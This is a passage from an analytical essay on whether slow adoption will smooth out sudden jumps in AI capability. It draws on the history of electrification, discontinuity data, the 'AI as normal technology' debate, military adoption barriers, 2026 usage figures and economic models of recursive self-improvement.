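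The comparison depends partly on the starting date. Electrically propelled submarines first appeared in the mid-1880s. If we count from then, the delay was nearly thirty years, slightly longer than the navies' delay with radio.

The long delays for electricity also include years when there was nothing to adopt. For example, militaries could not put radios in aircraft until they had aircraft. In 1888 Hertz discovered the property of radio waves that radar relies on, but engineers still had to invent radar, which Ding and Dafoe call the best example of a late application. Measured from the first working equipment, the delays in the table range from roughly ten to forty years. Only these shorter delays bear directly on the damping argument, because the rest of the wait was slow progress in the capability itself.

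War could shorten the delays too. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap and plentiful electricity with making this kind of surge possible. Factories had already spent decades electrifying, and the increase in military output then took four years.

They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. This extrapolates from a single case, and they note evidence that the wait for productivity gains from general-purpose technologies has shortened over time.

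Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Horowitz's scenario in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the military gap between the United States, China and others. They reply that buying a dynamo was not enough to electrify an army, and that countries with strong civilian industries will pull ahead. Ding later applied similar reasoning to whole economies in a book. According to a review in Asia Policy (2025), he argues that power shifts to the country that puts a general-purpose technology to use fastest, regardless of where it was invented. The reviewer found this argument provocative but unsatisfying.

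### How factories electrified

Electric motors in factories are the best-known example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. In 1990 economists were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for productivity, and the economic historian Paul David offered electricity as a precedent. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his paper, David thought the computers of 1990 were at about the same stage as electricity in 1900, twenty years after the main breakthroughs. Factories did not get large gains from electricity until the 1920s.

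*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory power system that had to change first. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop work in an entire room.

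Factories began using electric motors around 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Engineers later divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts, so that managers could arrange the machines to suit the work.

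Most of the benefit came from this rearrangement. According to *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*, electric drive saved only a little energy, and the larger gain was more output from the same labour and capital.

David attributes much of the delay to old factories that still worked, which their owners had little reason to scrap. The new layouts also often needed new buildings, which engineers and architects were still learning to design. Devine adds that in 1891 large factories could still run their machinery more cheaply on steam, so electric power was not yet the better technology for them.

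According to horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, electric motors accounted for under 5 percent of American factory horsepower in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 55 percent in 1919 and 82 percent in 1929. Their share rose fastest from 1914 to 1919, by just over 3 percentage points a year.

By Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour worked grew 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. The timing fits David's account, but much else changed after the First World War. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of five industrial countries that questioned whether using more electricity raised productivity, and later research based on patents that found it did.

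### What other technologies show

Electricity may be a famous example partly because it was slow, so it helps to look at more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and deaths from syphilis. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their results are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

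Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with the earlier trend. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The two AI measures in the collection, image recognition error rates up to 2012 and chess program ratings up to 2018, had no jump of even ten years.

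Two of the cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that sudden advances have gradual effects. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though the evidence for this is weak. Penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of the trend, and neither did anything else between 1916 and 2015.

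Neither case shows slow adoption smoothing out a jump, however. Energy per dollar is another property of the bomb, and a poor measure of how much the bomb changed the world. Even if nuclear explosives had cost as much per unit of energy as TNT, they would still have let a single aircraft destroy a city. For penicillin, AI Impacts briefly examined how well doctors could treat syphilis and the full cost of treatment, and found no large jump in either, so there may have been no sudden advance for slow adoption to smooth out.

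AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measure. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is one desirable quality among many. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, is closer to the purpose of the whole activity.

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over 10 years | Total jumps | Trends with a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
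| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 73 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types, including effects on society | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Features of actual products jumped more often than technical measures did. Technical measures should have jumped most if jumps happened in the laboratory and faded before they affected the world. A better explanation is that builders can break a record for one feature by sacrificing others, for example by building an enormous ship that is too expensive to run. Overall performance is harder to raise this way because losses in other features lower it.

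The differences are less certain than they look from the totals. At least 37 of the 73 jumps in product features come from two subjects, the size of Royal Navy ships and the height of structures, and AI Impacts measured the height of structures in four overlapping ways. The last row covers only eight mixed trends. The one that jumped appears to be book production in Western Europe, where the printing press most clearly affected the growth rate. Production had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the press arrived it was doubling every 43 years.

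Most of the trends also record the best anyone had achieved, which is a poor guide to what ordinary users were doing. The collection is good evidence that large jumps in capability happen, but rarely, though it can't show how often slow adoption turns those jumps into gradual change.

### How much a delay smooths a jump

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the best available machine has been improving by 0.1 units a year and has reached 1 unit, when a new design suddenly reaches 10. At the old rate, those 9 units would have taken 90 years. Users switch to the new machine along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the last few convert:

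share of users = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−kt))

Here t is the number of years before or after the halfway point, and k is 4.39 divided by the number of years the share takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

If that rise takes 20 years, the share goes up by about 5.5 percentage points in the fastest year. Average performance rises that year by 5.5 percent of 9, or about 0.5 units, as much as in five years at the old rate. If the same rise takes one year, average performance goes up by 80 percent of 9, or 7.2 units, as much as in 72 years at the old rate.

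| Years for adoption to rise from 10 to 90 percent | Gain in the fastest year | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 72 |

The new machine is equally good in every row, so the smoothing depends only on the adoption lag. With yearly data, AI Impacts would report a discontinuity only if adoption took less than about nine years. If adoption matched the fastest pace at which American factories took up electric motors, average performance would rise each year by about 0.3 units, or three years of progress.

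The result also depends on how often someone measures performance. Suppose adoption takes 20 years but performance is measured only once a decade. In the middle ten years, the share of users rises from 25 to 75 percent and average performance rises by 4.5 units. That is 45 years of progress at the previous rate in ten years, which counts as a discontinuity of 35 years even though no single year stood out.

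The calculation assumes that everyone who switches gets the full benefit at once, but factories that switched to electric motors did not. Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory horsepower rose by 30 percentage points, and output per hour worked rose by 12 percent. Between 1919 and 1929, the motors' share rose by another 27 points, but output per hour rose by 72 percent. At the average growth rate of the previous forty years, a 72 percent increase would have taken about 35 years.

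The war and its aftermath probably affected both decades, so electricity can't explain the whole difference. But if David is right about what held the factories back, their owners had spent years installing motors without getting most of the benefit, and then got much of it within a decade. A productivity forecast based on the steady spread of motors would have missed that sudden gain.

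## The argument that slow adoption will smooth out jumps in AI

American factories spent decades installing electric motors and then got much of the benefit within about ten years, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee gradual effects. To conclude that it will have gradual effects in the case of AI, one needs five premises:

1. AI changes outcomes only when somebody uses it.
2. Organisations have to change how they work in order to use it well.
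3. Organisations change slowly.
4. Opponents and institutions adapt in the meantime.
5. AI resembles earlier technologies in these respects.

If all five are true, even a sudden jump in what AI can do should change the world gradually.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest civilian version of this argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is a tool people can keep under control and that institutions will shape its effects. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

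Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation. The tool has diffused once large numbers of law firms use it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists a way to measure each stage and what limits its speed.

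| Stage | What happens | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products | Studies of how much the products help | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Adoption | People and organisations start using the products | Surveys | Learning takes time, and so do safety checks |
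| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change | Economic statistics | Such changes are slow and often need collective agreement |

The later stages can also delay the earlier ones. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after playing itself for three hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to test each improvement on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess, so they expect slow adoption to delay new capabilities as well as their effects.

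In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they would expect gradual effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. So neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Testing it requires looking at what people do with AI and what happens as a result.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although Narayanan and Kapoor had said in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to that. All three still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results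 and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

The three also want to remove some of the obstacles they describe. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, and they ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could shorten them. This makes a smooth path harder to predict, because if discoveries pile up while awaiting trials, a reform that made trials much faster could release years' worth of them in a short time.

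### How many people have to use it

Hardly anyone disputes that an AI capability changes little if nobody uses it. But that doesn't mean every effect requires many users. Prescribing becomes safer across a country only as thousands of doctors adopt a new system, while one person using one model can settle a mathematical problem for everyone.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviews a year and a half of AI forecasts. He reports that in December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other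 open problems.

Mathematical knowledge changed almost as fast as the capability did, because nobody else had to adopt anything first. The same could be true of a cyberattack. Slow adoption can smooth an effect that adds up across many users, but not one that needs only a single user.

### Does AI need organisations to change?

AI systems often do better in tests than at work. Newman quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. The score is weak evidence that it can practise law, because much of a lawyer's skill is hard to test in a standardised exam. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false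 alarms.

Even an accurate system may not change the job much. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously read scans better within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 percent more radiologists since his prediction. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of separate tasks. He does not attribute the hiring to anything specific that radiologists have been found to do better than AI.

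AI may also speed up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they see this repeatedly, because earlier software has already made the easy parts faster and regulation often protects the slow ones. In law, opposing sides can both use AI to produce more arguments without making the courts more useful to the public.

Newman suggests that people who expect faster change could reply that earlier technologies forced organisations to rearrange their work, but AI might adapt itself to the job. A company doesn't have to redesign its office each time it hires somebody, because the new employee reads the files, asks colleagues how things work and learns from mistakes. An AI that could do the same would need far less reorganisation than an electric motor did.

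Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what employees know is unwritten, and that trade secrets and privacy rules keep other information out of AI training. In the post *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous critic theahura (2026) proposes getting around this by paying people to record themselves doing the work, then training the next model on the recordings.

Recordings might be enough to teach an AI an existing job, but they would help less with reorganising the work, which produced most of the benefit of electric motors. Still, an AI that could do an existing job for a fraction of the wage would change a great deal, even if the office otherwise ran as before. The claim that AI requires organisational change is therefore well supported for today's systems, but it becomes weaker the more an AI can learn a workplace for itself.

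### Eight barriers in the American armed forces

The most detailed military evidence comes from Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) combined his own experience with interviews in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He sorted the obstacles to adopting AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his case study, and considered which would survive a total war against a major power such as China.

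| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Culture | The Army treated drones as accessories for helicopter pilots | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one small attack drone | Much faster |
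| Politics | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of an old surveillance drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals | Output would rise, but shortages of parts would remain |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Faster, with some minimum standard of safety |
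| Integration | Army units lacked the training and procedures to use new drones well | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Commanders would still approve the use of force |

In one of Steckler's cases, the U.S. Army spent years adopting a technology without learning to use it well. Around 2006, it paired drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq. The brigade's commander said this raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014, the Army began a similar experiment with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, which it put under the command of helicopter units. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, and some units left theirs at home when they went to war.

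The Army nevertheless continued the programme until 2025. Officers who reported success got promoted, and junior leaders had no good way to pass on bad news. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The number of units that had Shadows would have been a very misleading measure of how much the drones were contributing.

A larger effort, the Replicator Initiative, began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It had delivered hundreds by then. Most of them were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts and let a committee of their officers choose the aircraft.

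These cases are good evidence that friction is strong in a peacetime army, but weaker evidence about how long it lasts, because Steckler relies on interviews and selected examples and doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes. He also chose a hard case, since he expects software-only AI to be easier to build and spread, although it would still meet resistance and problems of trust.

His account of war weakens the premise that organisations change slowly. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It now takes as little as two weeks. Ukrainian leaders also resisted small attack drones until the alternative was losing more ground. Peacetime estimates of friction could therefore be far too high for a country that feels threatened.

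Slow adoption smooths out a jump in AI only if some users adopt much earlier than others. If every hospital took exactly ten years to adopt a new AI system, none would use it for ten years and then all of them would start at once. A war can make many organisations abandon their objections in the same month, and so could a new law or a steep fall in price.

Steckler doesn't expect everything to speed up together. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first ones arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to make a meaningful difference. He thinks a major war would favour cheap, simple systems in large numbers while more sophisticated ones waited for parts, testing and trained people.

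Steckler would also keep some barriers. The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent in May 2025, but he would rather expand testing. He also wants minimum standards for new equipment and human accountability for the use of force. He cites the B-29 bomber, which the United States rushed into production during the Second World War and lost more often to engine trouble than to the enemy. Soldiers stop using equipment they don't trust, so removing a test can delay effective use even if it speeds up delivery.

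### Adoption and revenue in 2026

By late 2026, AI had spread widely among American businesses and workers, but most of them used it lightly. About a quarter of firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December. Gallup found in November that 53 percent of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

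User counts can exaggerate how much work AI does. Narayanan cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" as late as September.

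But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. *AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025 that describes a very fast takeoff, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion.

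Todd's forecasts can be sorted by whether they concern capability, use or outcome.

| Measure | Type | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Capability | 32 percent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Capability | 23 percent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by end of 2025 |
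| Work tasks that AI assists with | Use | 4 percent by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Use | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Outcome | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Forecasters badly underestimated AI capabilities, underestimated AI use by less, and correctly expected the economy as a whole to look much the same. This is the pattern the damping argument predicts, and it is probably the best recent evidence for that argument. The comparison is rough because the forecasts have different deadlines and units. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median prediction was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

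It is also too early to say what the steady economic statistics mean. A hundred billion dollars is about a tenth of one percent of world output, so AI revenue could grow several times over before it showed up in the statistics. We would expect steady output both early in a gradual change and before a sudden one.

Profit is an especially awkward measure of AI's effects because when every firm in an industry adopts a tool that cuts costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The flat 37 percent is evidence that few additional companies were gaining an advantage over their rivals, but AI could still have affected prices or the quality of what people bought.

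### Can institutions adapt faster than they adopt?

There is plenty of evidence that people adapt to new weapons. Russia and Ukraine learned to jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so more pilots now control their drones through long fibre-optic cables. Both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys to fool each other's surveillance. In one test that Steckler describes, US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

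Civilian institutions also have defences, some of which predate AI. Most American doctors use AI in some way, according to a medical association survey, but much of this is routine work such as transcribing notes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot.

The damping argument depends on institutions being slow to adopt AI but quick to adapt to it, which is a problem because they are often the same institutions. During the war in Iraq, American troops urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. By Steckler's account, delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

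Adaptation tends to be quick when people can respond by changing their own behaviour, as soldiers do when they spread out, or when existing rules cover the problem. It is slower when it requires new equipment or legislation. A criminal can use AI to forge documents without going through procurement or consulting a union, but the bank that has to detect the forgeries may need to do both.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected of society's defences against AI risks. That neglect is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it weakens the prediction that society will adapt in time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their view was partly a recommendation about how to treat AI. The claim that institutions will adapt depends on people following that recommendation more than any other part of the damping argument does.

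### Software that reaches existing devices at once

Navies had to build aircraft carriers and factories had to buy motors, but an AI company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, on phones and computers they already own. If a new capability reaches everyone at once, there may be no long adoption curve to smooth out the jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took roughly another year to reach 200 million. People still have to find out what a tool is good for and change their habits,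 so Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has sped up diffusion only slightly.

But the history of the thinking models also supports the objection. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began to select the thinking model automatically for some requests. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, use of these models rose dramatically. Users didn't need to learn anything or change their habits, because OpenAI had changed the product they already used.

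In the previous section's example, a machine's performance jumped from 1 unit to 10, but with a twenty-year adoption curve, average performance rose by only about 0.5 units in the fastest year. Suppose instead that half of the users already subscribe to an AI service, and the provider replaces the old model with the new one overnight. Average performance then rises by half of 9, or 4.5 units. At the old rate of 0.1 units a year, that increase would have taken 45 years.

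This assumes that subscribers benefit from the better model without changing anything else, and sometimes they do. The US military has been developing Maven, a system that helps find and process targets, since 2017. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said computer vision had increased the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised that to 5,000. The military had spent years fitting Maven into its work, so a later improvement in the software could take effect quickly.

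Maven also shows how another bottleneck can limit the result. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. This is far below 5,000, so the speed of processing targets was probably no longer the main limit on the number of strikes. Steckler says that faster targeting has made the bombing faster and larger without bringing strategic success. This counts as damping if we measure the strategic result, which changed little, but not if we measure the bombing faced by people living near the targets, which became much heavier.

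Some users won't accept an update straight away. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, the captain of one warship postponed an AI software update, unsure how the system would perform in combat. Hospitals and power stations have similar reasons to test a new model before relying on it.

The objection is therefore weak where people have not yet built AI into their work, or where mistakes are dangerous enough that somebody has to approve each change. It gets stronger as adoption rises, because an organisation goes through much of the disruption of adopting AI only once and can then receive many later improvements through the same product. So the slow adoption of the first useful systems is a poor guide to how quickly a jump would spread in 2030, when many more organisations may already depend on AI.

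### New organisations that displace old ones

Even if established organisations take decades to reform, competitors may adopt AI sooner. Newman suggests that early adopters could be nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that disregard the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. They could build their work around AI from the start and take customers from organisations that hadn't. The speed at which AI changed an industry would then depend on how fast the newcomers could grow, rather than how fast the older firms reformed.

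Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-built firms have 1 percent of a market and triple their output each year relative to the old firms. They have 8 percent of the market after two years, 45 percent after four and 88 percent after six. Their share rises from 10 to 90 percent in four years, even though none of the old firms has reformed. In the earlier example of a machine that jumps from 1 to 10 units, adoption at this speed raises average performance by 2.4 units in the fastest year, which equals 24 years of progress at the old rate.

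If the newcomers only double their relative output each year, the same rise takes a little over six years. Start-ups rarely sustain either pace for long, partly because they have to recruit and train people. AI might loosen that limit. Newman cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of AI systems as good as its best engineers. A new firm that could copy its best workers would depend more on computing power and customers than on hiring.

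Some small organisations have already moved faster than large ones. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build a cheap attack drone based on an Iranian design. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. A Ukrainian drone maker working with a British partner won the first phase of a Pentagon competition worth over $1 billion, scoring more than ten points above the runner-up.

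Anthropic and OpenAI are young and have grown very fast, but much of their business is selling AI to established companies. Their revenue is therefore better evidence of how quickly a new firm can grow than of AI-built firms displacing old ones. The drone makers haven't displaced anyone yet either. Steckler says it is unclear how far SpektreWorks can expand production. Its customer is still the Pentagon, which decides how to use the drones.

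Established firms can also defend themselves. Steckler describes a long history of big defence companies buying or blocking their rivals, and some of the newer firms have begun buying smaller ones. In other fields, a newcomer needs a licence, insurance and the trust of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety law and the fear of liability to hold back reckless companies, and they think poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that even human-level AI would let bureaucracies run without people.

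Displacement is therefore most plausible in businesses that deliver their product digitally and need no licence, such as software or some kinds of marketing. It would probably take longer in manufacturing, because factories take time to build no matter who designs them. The argument that slow adoption will smooth out jumps in AI is strongest for courts, tax offices and armies, which usually have no domestic competitors.

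For armies, however, the competitor is another country's army. An army that hasn't reformed can survive for decades without anyone finding out how weak it has become, until it fights one that has reformed. Russia was slow to adopt electrical communications for decades, and much of the harm from that delay came in one battle in 1914. Where war is the only real test, slow reform can lead to a long period of apparent stability followed by a sudden defeat.

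### AI as a tool

For AI that people use as a tool, the damping argument is strongest when a hospital, ministry or peacetime army is adopting the technology for the first time. Staff must learn to use the system, check its work and answer for mistakes, and the radiology and drone cases suggest that this takes years. The argument is weaker once an organisation has built its routines around a product that the supplier can upgrade overnight, or where a newcomer can take its customers. It gives little reassurance about hostile uses, because a single attacker may be enough to cause harm and defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers.

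Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool that people supervise indefinitely, and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling how it does them. theahura sees no reason why AI couldn't also manage other AI systems. If it can, the learning, checking and approving that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies would no longer have to happen at human speed, although laws and customers could still require people to do this work.

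Narayanan and Kapoor believe that most limits on AI lie outside the technology, and therefore that AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

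## Self-improving AI: when the developer is also the user

Narayanan and Kapoor had good reason to single out self-improvement. The damping argument depends on a gap between the people who build an AI system and the people who must learn to use it, and in AI research these are the same people. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for an outside customer, regulator or army to adopt them. One generation of AI can therefore help build the next before the rest of society has responded to the first.

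AI companies have adopted their own tools quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, so the growth partly reflects a low starting point. Even so, adoption was fast compared with the US Navy's integration of radio, which took about fifteen years.

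### How research can speed itself up

Economists often describe research with an equation from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, defined so that doubling A halves the computing power a company needs to train an equally capable model. E is research effort, c is a constant, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

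When people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. If AI does the research, E rises with A, because better software gets more research out of the same computers. If E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of the software is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

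When progress is steady, r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of the software takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. The table sets β at 1 and the first doubling time at one year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
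|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in every row, so a fairly small difference in r determines whether the takeoff happens within six years or takes a generation.

Even the fast case is a continuous takeoff, and whether it looks like a jump depends on how often people check. Suppose a regulator examines the company's software every two years. With r at 1.2, the software is about 4.5 times better at the first examination than at the start. It is another 8.6 times better by the second and another 47 times better by the third. Engineers who test it every week would see no sudden jump. But if the regulator spent the last two years writing rules based on its second examination, those rules would be designed for software 47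 times worse than what the company now has.

The equation also can't hold forever. With r at 1.2 it reaches infinity in less than eight years, and real software must run into some limit before then.

### What r might be

Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy covered software, hardware research and spending on computing power, and included the period when AI does only part of the work. Two papers in 2025 concentrated on software. Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated the returns to software research (r) and argued that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated that research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then modelled what would follow. Besides r, they had to estimate how much full automation would speed up progress at the start, how much AI researchers working in parallel would get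 in each other's way, and how far software is from its limits. Together with r, these determine how long an acceleration lasts.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. They take software and research effort to have each been tripling every year, which gives an r of exactly 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

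That result is fragile because estimates of yearly software improvement in the studies they collect range from 1.5 times to 10 times. If research effort triples every year, those estimates imply the following values of r.

| Estimated yearly improvement in software | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
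| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of this range, and less than half as long at the top. The historical data are compatible with both. Research effort is also hard to measure, because companies don't publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI assistance.

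The condition r > 1 also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback from software to research effort must be in the meantime. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. One point on the index corresponds to roughly 15 percent better software. If r is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

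To see how close AI companies were to a 15 percent productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of 15. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true gain per point even lower.

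But the 15 percent threshold depends on r. If software has been improving tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which AI companies have already passed according to the same survey. I therefore think the calculation is a good way to track the feedback over time, but weak evidence about whether AI companies had passed the threshold in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

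### Friction inside the loop

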